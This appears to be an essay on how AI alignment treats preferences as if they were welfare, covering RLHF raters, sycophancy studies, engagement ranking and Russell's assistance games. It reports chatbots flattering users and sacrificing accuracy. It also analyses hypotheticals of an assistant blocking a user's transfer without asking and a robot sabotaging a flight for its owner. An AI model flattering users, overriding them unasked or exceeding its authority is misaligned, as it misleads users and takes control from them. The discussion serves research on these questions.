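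Raters usually aren't the people who asked the questions. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained an influential early system using raters' preferences. They acknowledged that they had aligned it to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) quotes this as an example of researchers facing the difficulty of treating preference data as representative.

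Developers often tell raters what to look for, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Suppose a rater enjoys a cruel joke but marks it as the worse answer because her instructions are to penalise cruelty. Her choice shows which answer she judged better under the instructions, which may not be the answer she prefers all things considered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise developers for treating such judgements and preferences as the same. So even if total preferences determined welfare, rewards might not represent them.

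### From preference to welfare in AI research

Some AI researchers nonetheless move from preferences to welfare much as the economists Broome criticised did. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, ask when an AI system could safely make decisions such as setting tax rates. They start with a person's preference relation and use Debreu's theorem to show that a utility function can represent it. They then call such functions "proxies for the intrinsic welfare levels of individuals". They combine everyone's utilities into a social welfare function and define an AI agent as aligned if and only if it always takes the actions that maximise expected social welfare, with future welfare discounted.

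Debreu's theorem has no premise about welfare, so it can't justify calling utilities proxies for welfare. Berdoz and Wattenhofer make that link just before the theorem, where they suppose that a person facing two outcomes judges by introspection how much satisfaction, or welfare, each would give her, and prefers the one that would give her more. They don't defend this assumption. They take more care over the questions that worried the ordinalists, and discuss how the choice of a social welfare function depends on whether utilities are measurable and comparable between people.

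In their proposal, the AI system predicts the results of a policy and asks a sample of citizens for their utilities. Suppose Yusuf, who has no children, gives the present situation a utility of 60 and a future with higher taxes and better schools 80. He expects to be poorer in that future but wants other people's children to have a good education. The system would record a gain of 20 in Yusuf's welfare. If the children's parents also report higher utilities, the system would count each family's benefit once for the family and again for everyone who wishes them well.

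Berdoz and Wattenhofer discount future utility because people prefer immediate rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, for example, a person's welfare in fifty years would count for only 8% as much as her welfare now. Pigou thought this impatience was a mistake that governments should correct, but an AI government that discounted welfare for this reason would make the mistake part of its aims.

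Writing that is critical of preferences can also combine the two meanings. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, refers to a recognised connection between satisfying preferences and "good/utility", as if good and utility were the same thing. She also reports that alignment methods rely on the idea that well-being increases as people's preferences are satisfied. She doesn't endorse this idea, and points out that preferences can be misinformed or adapted to hardship.

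Smart and colleagues, who want AI researchers to rely less on economics, write that economists and philosophers generally assume people try to maximise something, such as money, love or, most often, "expected utility". Listing utility with money and love makes it sound like another thing people want, but in standard economic theory it only represents their preferences.

These examples don't show how common the confusion is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid it and warn that the sum of people's elicited preferences may not track their welfare.

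### What 94 papers mean by "values"

Smart and colleagues studied more systematically what AI researchers assume about human values. They began with four influential papers on training AI systems, found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and selected 94 that dealt with aligning AI with human values. Two people read each paper and answered a list of questions about it.

They found that 79% of the 94 papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values. They classified 87% as using utility maximisation, either openly or implicitly, and another 9% as basing values on principles instead of preferences. Most of the papers (91%) didn't identify whose values AI systems should follow.

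The figure for preferences is probably higher than it would be for alignment research as a whole. All four starting papers are closely associated with learning from human preferences, so papers that cite them are likely to use or discuss the same methods.

The figure for undefined values is less certain than it looks, because the readers often disagreed about what counts as a definition. They agreed on whether a paper defined values 75% of the time, but two readers will often agree by chance when most papers fall into one category. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, is 0 when readers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was only 0.22 for this question, compared with 0.47 for whether a paper based values on preferences or principles.

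The review's 87% figure also doesn't show that those papers treat utility as welfare. Smart and colleagues count training a chatbot to get high rewards as utility maximisation, so the figure doesn't surprise them. A researcher can train a chatbot this way while believing that rewards only predict raters' choices. Using preferences as a stand-in for *values* also differs from using them as a stand-in for *welfare*, because people value many things besides their own good. The review does show that papers in this field often leave unclear what preferences are supposed to represent, and a reader usually can't learn from them whether a higher reward means that people are better off.

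### Answers that flatter people

A reward model that predicted choices perfectly would still be a poor guide to users' welfare if people preferred answers that were bad for them. AI researchers have looked for such answers mainly by studying *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI models on requests for advice. The models approved of what users had done 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models approved of their actions in 51% of cases.

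The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a quarrel and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved. Across the three experiments, participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. Approval also made them more convinced that they were right, and 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship. In the chatbot experiment, approval raised the quality rating by 0.46 of a point on a seven-point scale and lowered willingness to repair the relationship by 0.49.

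These experiments measured people's judgements and intentions, and didn't follow participants to see what happened afterwards. If someone is in the wrong and doesn't apologise, the clearest loss is to the other person, though the person who doesn't apologise may also lose a friend. In the live conversations, we also don't know who was at fault, because the chatbot heard only one side. The researchers compared approval with disapproval, so we can't tell from these results how either would compare with a neutral reply.

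In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to talk to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a challenging one, without telling them which was which. The flattering chatbot was the one that 54.6% would most like to continue talking to, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

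In a separate three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. At the end, people with the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is a fifth of a standard deviation. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person who had the flattering chatbot would be less satisfied than a random person who had the neutral one about 56% of the time.

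Satisfaction with one's social life is closer to welfare than willingness to apologise is, but it is only one part of how a life is going. People also felt better after talking to the flattering chatbot than after the neutral one, and they spent no less time with others. A hedonist would have to weigh people's better moods against their lower satisfaction, and the study provides no way to do that. The researchers described their measure of social satisfaction as exploratory, so the result needs confirmation.

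Accuracy can suffer as well. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared chatbots with different instructions on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. When the questioner pushed back, a chatbot told to put accuracy before agreement was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for one with no special instructions and 8.7% for a strongly flattering one. Yet people who used these chatbots for everyday tasks found the accurate one less respectful and less satisfying than the others. This is a reason to distrust such ratings as evidence of accuracy, but users didn't clearly lose anything by working with a flattering chatbot, since the quality of their final writing was about the same with all of them.

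*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a 2026 study of people's accounts of ChatGPT, includes reports that its validation improved users' mental health and complaints that its constant agreement made its feedback worthless. The study has no comparison group, so we can't tell whether those who felt better would have improved anyway. But someone who blames herself for everything may well need to hear that she did nothing wrong.

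### Liking a chatbot at first

Few experiments have measured psychological health directly. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues did so in two trials with 3,534 people in total (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). They altered a language model's internal activity to make it warmer and more eager to form a relationship, or colder and more formal. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

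On scales from 0 to 100, people rated the warmer versions of the AI about 7 points more engaging and 5 points more likeable than the colder ones, but no more helpful. The warmer versions also made people sadder when the conversations ended. But Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychological and social health from four weeks of using the AI. This suggests that people can enjoy a chatbot and become attached to it without being better off by these measures, though it doesn't show that the AI harmed anyone.

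The warmer versions were rated 11 points more engaging in the first conversation but only 4 points more by the twentieth. A reward model trained only on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much people enjoy a warm chatbot once they are used to it. Asking people again after a month would correct that error, but developers still wouldn't know whether the chatbot was good for those people.

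None of these experiments trained a chatbot on the participants' ratings. Cheng and colleagues think training for immediate satisfaction has probably already made AI models more flattering. If 60% of raters choose a flattering answer over an honest one, the reward gap is only 0.4, but training for the highest reward still pushes the chatbot towards flattering everyone, including people who would have chosen the honest answer. Developers usually limit this effect by penalising large changes from the chatbot's earlier behaviour, and they can also tell raters to mark flattery down.

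### Tweets people read and tweets people want

Social media companies can learn from behaviour without asking anyone to compare two answers. In 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying, sharing or lingering. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this ranking with what users said they wanted.

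Researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users, the first ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then said of each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, they liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. Among political tweets, however, they liked the ranked ones less, by 0.18 of a standard deviation. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site with the ranking than without it.

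So the ranking gave people more of what held their attention, and somewhat less of the political content they said they wanted. These two kinds of evidence about preference conflict, and neither measures welfare. Milli and colleagues also asked how each tweet made people feel. The ranked tweets made them angrier by 0.27 standard deviations, sadder and more anxious by smaller amounts, but also happier by 0.12. The study didn't track whether these feelings about single tweets lasted. A user may also want to know about an injustice even though it angers her, much as people who left Facebook gave up news that they may have valued.

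Milli and colleagues then took the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated and picked the ten she most wanted to see. These tweets made people happier and less angry than Twitter's ranking did. They also contained less hostility, but almost entirely because they included fewer attacks on the user's own political side; attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's ranking. People may feel better reading such tweets, but they would also hear less from those who disagree with them, and we can't tell from their ratings whether that is good for them.

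## What AI systems should aim at if preferences are not welfare

Suppose developers solved the problems with ratings and clicks, and built an assistant that knew exactly what each user prefers, all things considered. Esther, who is 60 and has saved $40,000, asks it to help her give $30,000 to famine relief. She has worked out what this will do to her retirement and would still rather give the money. An assistant that serves her total preferences will make the transfer. Her welfare affects its decision only as far as she cares about it.

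Many people would want the assistant to do this. But it hasn't made Esther better off, and a developer who claimed the assistant maximises users' welfare would be describing her sacrifice as a benefit. With one user, this mistake may only affect how we describe the assistant, but it can change what a system does if the system adds up many people's preferences to decide whom to help.

### Counting a child twice

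Teresa cares about the welfare of her young son, Sam, exactly as much as her own. Sam cares only about his own. An AI system has to choose between option X, which gives Sam 10 units of welfare, and option Y, which gives Teresa 12. We assume that these amounts can be compared, which many ordinalists would deny, and that each person's utility is the total of the welfare that person cares about.

| | Option X | Option Y |
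|---|---|---|
| Sam's welfare | 10 | 0 |
| Teresa's welfare | 0 | 12 |
| **Total welfare** | **10** | **12** |
| Sam's utility | 10 | 0 |
| Teresa's utility | 10 | 12 |
| **Total utility** | **20** | **12** |

X gives Sam 10 units of welfare and Y gives Teresa 12, so Y produces more welfare. But a system that adds up preferences chooses X, because Sam's 10 units count in both his utility and Teresa's, while Teresa's 12 count only in hers because Sam doesn't care about them. The system chooses X even though Teresa, the only one who gives both of them equal weight, prefers Y.

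We could halve Teresa's utilities because she spreads her concern over two people, but X would still win by 15 to 6. The system would choose Y only if we counted Teresa's preferences more than five times as heavily as Sam's.

If seeing Sam do well makes Teresa happier and adds 3 units to her own welfare, then X produces 13 units in total and really is better than Y. Sen calls this sympathy. But it is a mistake to add all of Sam's 10 units to Teresa's welfare just because she cares about him.

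To avoid this kind of confusion, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of preference. *Welfare preferences* rank outcomes by how they affect the person's welfare. *All-things-considered preferences* also take in social and moral considerations, as Hausman's total rankings do. *Elicited preferences* are whatever an alignment method collects. Harsanyi's theorem, which some AI researchers cite as a reason to add up utilities, applies most naturally to welfare preferences. Teresa prefers Y by 12 to 0 in her welfare preferences and by only 12 to 10 in her all-things-considered preferences. If the system adds up welfare preferences, it chooses Y.

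Which preferences a developer should collect depends on what she wants to know. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, developers ask users whether they would personally enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers may be a good guide to what would benefit users in the short run. But the developers didn't ask whether it is wrong to copy a writer's work, and the same users might think it is.

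### What Russell means by "preferences"

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) makes the best-known proposal for AI systems that serve human preferences in *Human Compatible*. He sets out three principles: a machine's only objective should be to maximise the realisation of human preferences, it should start uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour.

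Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Russell as someone who aims at self-regarding preferences, those that concern only what is best for the person who has them, but his own definition is much wider. He asks us to imagine watching two films, each showing in full detail a future life we might lead, and then saying which we prefer. He calls such preferences "all-encompassing" and says they cover everything we might care about. He later makes clear that they include the welfare of other people and animals. So they are total preferences, and Esther's wish to relieve a famine is one of them.

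Yet Russell often equates satisfying these preferences with benefiting people. He says that his first principle makes a machine beneficial to humans, and that giving the machine a goal of surviving would add an incentive not strictly aligned with human well-being. He also quotes with approval Harsanyi's view that a person's own wants and preferences are the ultimate test of what is good for him, which implies that Esther's gift can't be a sacrifice.

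The double counting appears when Russell discusses conflicts between people. A robot called Robbie has to help Alice and Bob. Let a be Alice's own well-being and b be Bob's. If Alice cares about Bob to degree p, and Bob cares about Alice to degree q, then

Alice's utility = a + pb

Bob's utility = b + qa

and Robbie maximises the sum, which comes to

(1 + q)a + (1 + p)b.

So the more Bob cares about Alice, the more her well-being counts. In the first example, Teresa's degree of caring about Sam is 1 and his about her is 0, so his welfare counts twice and hers counts once. In a larger group, the weight on each person's well-being is 1 plus the sum of the degrees to which everyone else cares about that person, so a popular person counts for more than a lonely one.

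Russell notes that Robbie will typically leave a kind Bob with less well-being than a selfish Alice, and he asks whether this is unfair. He answers that Bob would be at peace with the outcome and would resist any transfer from Alice to himself, because that would make him less happy overall. For readers who find this unrealistic, he gives the example of Alice being Bob's newborn daughter.

But his model implies the opposite. Suppose Robbie has given Alice and Bob each a share of some money, divided so that the sum of their utilities is as high as possible. Moving one more dollar from Alice to Bob would then leave the sum almost unchanged. Alice, who is selfish, would lose utility, so Bob must gain about as much and would therefore welcome the dollar. Similarly, a father may want his newborn daughter to have more than he does because she needs more, but Robbie would give her even more than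 her father wants her to have.

Russell also leaves unclear what the sum measures, since he calls the same quantity Bob's "overall utility" and his "overall happiness". If Bob's concern for Alice makes him happier when she does well, Robbie maximises total happiness and a hedonist has no reason to object. But Russell has just said he will assume that people really care about one another and do not merely want a warm glow. The man on the train really cared about the stranger, though her recovery never made him happier.

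Russell suggests one correction. Like Harsanyi, he would give little or no weight to malice, which the formula represents as a negative degree of caring. This stops people from losing out because others hate them, but they still gain an advantage if others love them.

Adding up utilities is attractive because nobody has to choose one set of values for everyone. An essay in the magazine Noema argued that AI systems must recognise plural beliefs and cultures. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell replied that this is far from impossible, giving the example of an AI that maximises the sum of utilities for all of humanity. Such an AI could serve people who want very different things, but we would still have to decide how much each person's wishes should count.

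### Obeying Esther because the money is hers

A developer could give up the sum and have the assistant satisfy a person's preferences because that person has the authority to decide. Esther's assistant would then make the transfer because the money is hers, whether or not giving it away is good for her. Broome thought a government might have a similar reason to respect the farmers who opposed the flood works.

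The assistant has to find out what Esther has decided, check that she understands the consequences, and carry out her decision. It doesn't need a measure of her welfare or of how strongly she wants to give. It also has no reason to add her sister's wishes to Esther's, since her sister has no authority over the savings.

Russell comes close to this view when he discusses a woman called Harriet who wants to climb Everest. Robbie shouldn't pick her up and put her on the summit, because the challenge is part of what she wants. He adds that Robbie might have to accept her *right* to expose herself to an appreciable risk of death. People can have a right to take risks that are bad for them.

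People's authority over their own decisions also gives an assistant a reason not to manipulate them. Russell points out that a social media algorithm can get more clicks by changing its users' preferences to make them more predictable. Similarly, a machine that only had to satisfy as many preferences as possible might do best by making people want whatever is easiest to provide. If the assistant obeys Esther because the decision is hers, it can't first manipulate her into making a particular decision.

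The main objection is that we can't learn from a person's preferences where their authority ends. In another of Russell's stories, Harriet has a meeting with the secretary-general on the evening of her anniversary dinner, so Robbie arranges a computer malfunction that delays the secretary-general's plane. Harriet has authority over her own diary but not over other people's flights. Russell doubts that laws could close every loophole that a clever and perfectly loyal machine would find.

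Her state of mind may also put her authority in doubt. If Esther is giving away her savings during a manic episode, she may want them back in a week. The assistant would need a test of whether she is fit to decide, but one strict enough to protect her might also stop people who are only unusually generous.

### Choices as evidence of Esther's welfare

Designers could also keep Russell's method but change what the machine tries to learn. AI researchers call his approach an *assistance game*. The human and the machine both try to achieve the human's objective, but only the human knows what it is, so the machine has to learn about it from what she does.

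Slides from a talk by Russell include a simple example (Future of Life Institute, 2019). Harriet values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51 cents. Robbie knows only that the two values add up to a dollar, and it thinks every way of dividing the dollar is equally likely. Harriet first makes two items while Robbie watches. Robbie then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

| Harriet makes | Worth to her | Robbie then makes | Total value to Harriet |
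|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | $0.98 | 90 paperclips | $45.08 |
| Two staples | $1.02 | 90 staples | $46.92 |
| One of each | $1.00 | 50 of each | $51.00 |

If Harriet were alone, she would make two staples. But that would lead Robbie to think she cares much more about staples than she does. So she gives up two cents and makes one staple and one paperclip, to show that she values them about equally. With Robbie watching, she would make two staples only if she valued each at more than about 55 cents. Robbie can interpret her choice correctly because the robot takes into account that she knows it is watching.

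Researchers have continued to develop the idea. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the human's choices as signals and allows people to differ in their tastes and how well they reason. *AssistanceZero* (2025) studies how to solve assistance games at a larger scale, and suggests that these games could remove an incentive to deceive that training on human feedback creates. A chatbot trained on feedback can earn a high reward for an answer that only looks good to a rater, whereas an assistant in an assistance game does well only if it achieves what the human wants.

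In these games the hidden quantity is what the human wants. Russell says people's choices between incompletely described options are evidence of their preferences and don't constitute them. We could go further, as Hausman and McPherson recommend, and let the hidden quantity be Harriet's *welfare*. The machine would then aim at her good while staying unsure what it is, and it could learn from her choices without assuming she always chooses well.

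Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, show that someone who sometimes chooses by mistake can do better with a machine that ranks the options differently than she does. In their example, Alice has three routes to choose from. The first is best for her, but 10% of the time she mistakenly picks the second. A map app that ranks the routes as she does would offer her the first two, and she would still go wrong 10% of the time. An app that wrongly ranks the third route above the second would offer her the first and third, which she never confuses, so she would always take the best route.

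Song and colleagues say that their algorithms can increase "welfare", but they measure it by each user's true ranking, whatever her reasons for it. To learn what is good for her, a machine would also need information about her motives. Esther would give to famine relief whether or not it was good for her, so her request gives the machine almost no evidence about her own good.

This is a serious problem for the assistance game, because one of its main attractions is that it gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains that a machine uncertain about what a person wants can treat her decision to shut it down as evidence about her preferences. But that works only if her decision is also evidence about whatever the machine is trying to maximise.

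Suppose the assistant is considering blocking Esther's transfer, and thinks there is an 80% chance that this would raise her welfare by 10 units and a 20% chance that it would lower it by 10. If it blocks the transfer without asking, her expected gain is 6 units. If it asks first, and Esther objects exactly when blocking would be bad for her, her expected gain is 8, because she prevents the loss. In that case the assistant should ask. But Esther will in fact object either way, because she is thinking about the famine. Her expected gain if the assistant asks is then 0, so an assistant that maximises her welfare will block the transfer without asking.

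A developer could add a rule that the assistant must always obey Esther about her own money. That would solve the problem, but only by appealing again to her authority, since the evidence from her choices wouldn't justify the rule.

### Aiming at welfare directly

An assistant that aims at welfare could use what it knows about a person's health, mood, sleep and friendships, and needn't rely mainly on the person's choices. We would expect the same of someone who cares about us for our own sake. Using this knowledge might also keep the assistant from flattering people who would be better off with an honest answer.

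*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* partly takes this approach. It argues that an assistant should keep track of a person's condition as well as her preferences, because her condition helps determine whether she needs help now and in what form. If Esther asks for the transfer at four in the morning after a week of bad sleep, for example, the assistant might suggest that she confirm it after breakfast.

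To go further, developers would need a theory of welfare. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which studies whether AI models consider the welfare of other AI models, faces the same problem. It has to distinguish *experience-regard* (trying to improve another's experiences) from *preference-regard* (trying to satisfy another's preferences). Developers who want an assistant to care about Esther must make the same choice. An assistant that aims to satisfy her preferences will again count her sacrifice as a benefit. If developers choose pleasure instead, they have to address the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning, quoted by Russell, that a superintelligent machine might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

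AI systems could try to make do with Hausman's platitudes about what is good for people. But he considers these a questionable basis for coercion, and refusing to transfer Esther's money comes close to coercion, especially if she has no other way to send it.

Developers also have to decide whose welfare the assistant should promote. If it promotes only Esther's, it will try to stop her from giving. If it promotes everyone's, it may conclude that her money would do far more good as famine relief, and try to give it away even if she wants to keep it. Russell describes a similar problem, in which Harriet comes home hungry and her robot, Robbie, tells her to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need its help more urgently. He points out that nobody would buy such a robot.

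Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, call a system *directly* aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and *socially* aligned if it pursues society's broader goals, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. They use a social welfare function to describe ideal social alignment, but consider the ideal unattainable in practice. They settle for a partial ranking, which leaves some outcomes unranked, and expect much of social alignment to come from laws, markets and social norms.

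### Standards for the job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI system should aim to follow standards that suit its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. People who disagree about what makes a life go well can still agree that a self-driving car should stop at a red light.

In their view, developers already do something like this, because raters who follow instructions about helpfulness or harmlessness are teaching the system a standard for chatbots. For a general-purpose assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest the ideal of a *good assistant*. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person values. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her understand her options without pretending to know which is best. It lets her values change without manipulating them, and it refuses to harm other people for her.

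A good assistant would probably tell Esther how much income she would lose and ask whether she has kept enough for emergencies. If she still wanted to give, it would make the transfer. An assistant that simply respected her authority would do the same. But standards can vary with the system's role. The members of a pension fund might agree that its system should wait a week before releasing anyone's savings, because they know they sometimes act rashly.

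People may not agree on which norms an AI system should follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that it could follow norms that people *would* agree to if they bargained. When a system has little effect on outsiders, groups that disagree can each use their own norms. When it could seriously harm others, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards. They also think people can agree on norms more easily than on a ranking of all possible outcomes.

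That last point seems right, but hypothetical agreement is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. If nobody has actually bargained, somebody has to predict what people would agree to, and that will often be the developer. A company that makes money from long conversations may sincerely believe that users would agree to a very chatty assistant.

Actual negotiation can be unfair too. Li warns that it could worsen existing inequalities, because some communities are much better equipped than others to work out and communicate what they want. She cites a 2024 study in which members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI that differed from the developers' own. She also describes a 2025 proposal by Edelman and colleagues that AI systems learn *thick* values, which come with reasons why they deserve to be norms. Without such reasons, a system might adopt norms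 that result only from addiction, manipulation or unequal power.

People who negotiate fairly still have to consider how preferences relate to welfare. To write a standard for Esther's assistant, they have to decide whether it may ever overrule her for her own good, which requires some view of what her good is. But they don't have to give the same answer for every system. They could tell a banking assistant to warn its customers and then obey them, in which case it would send Esther's money to famine relief. They could also tell a system that divides a city's budget to count only what each resident would gain for herself, so that it would count Sam's welfare once.
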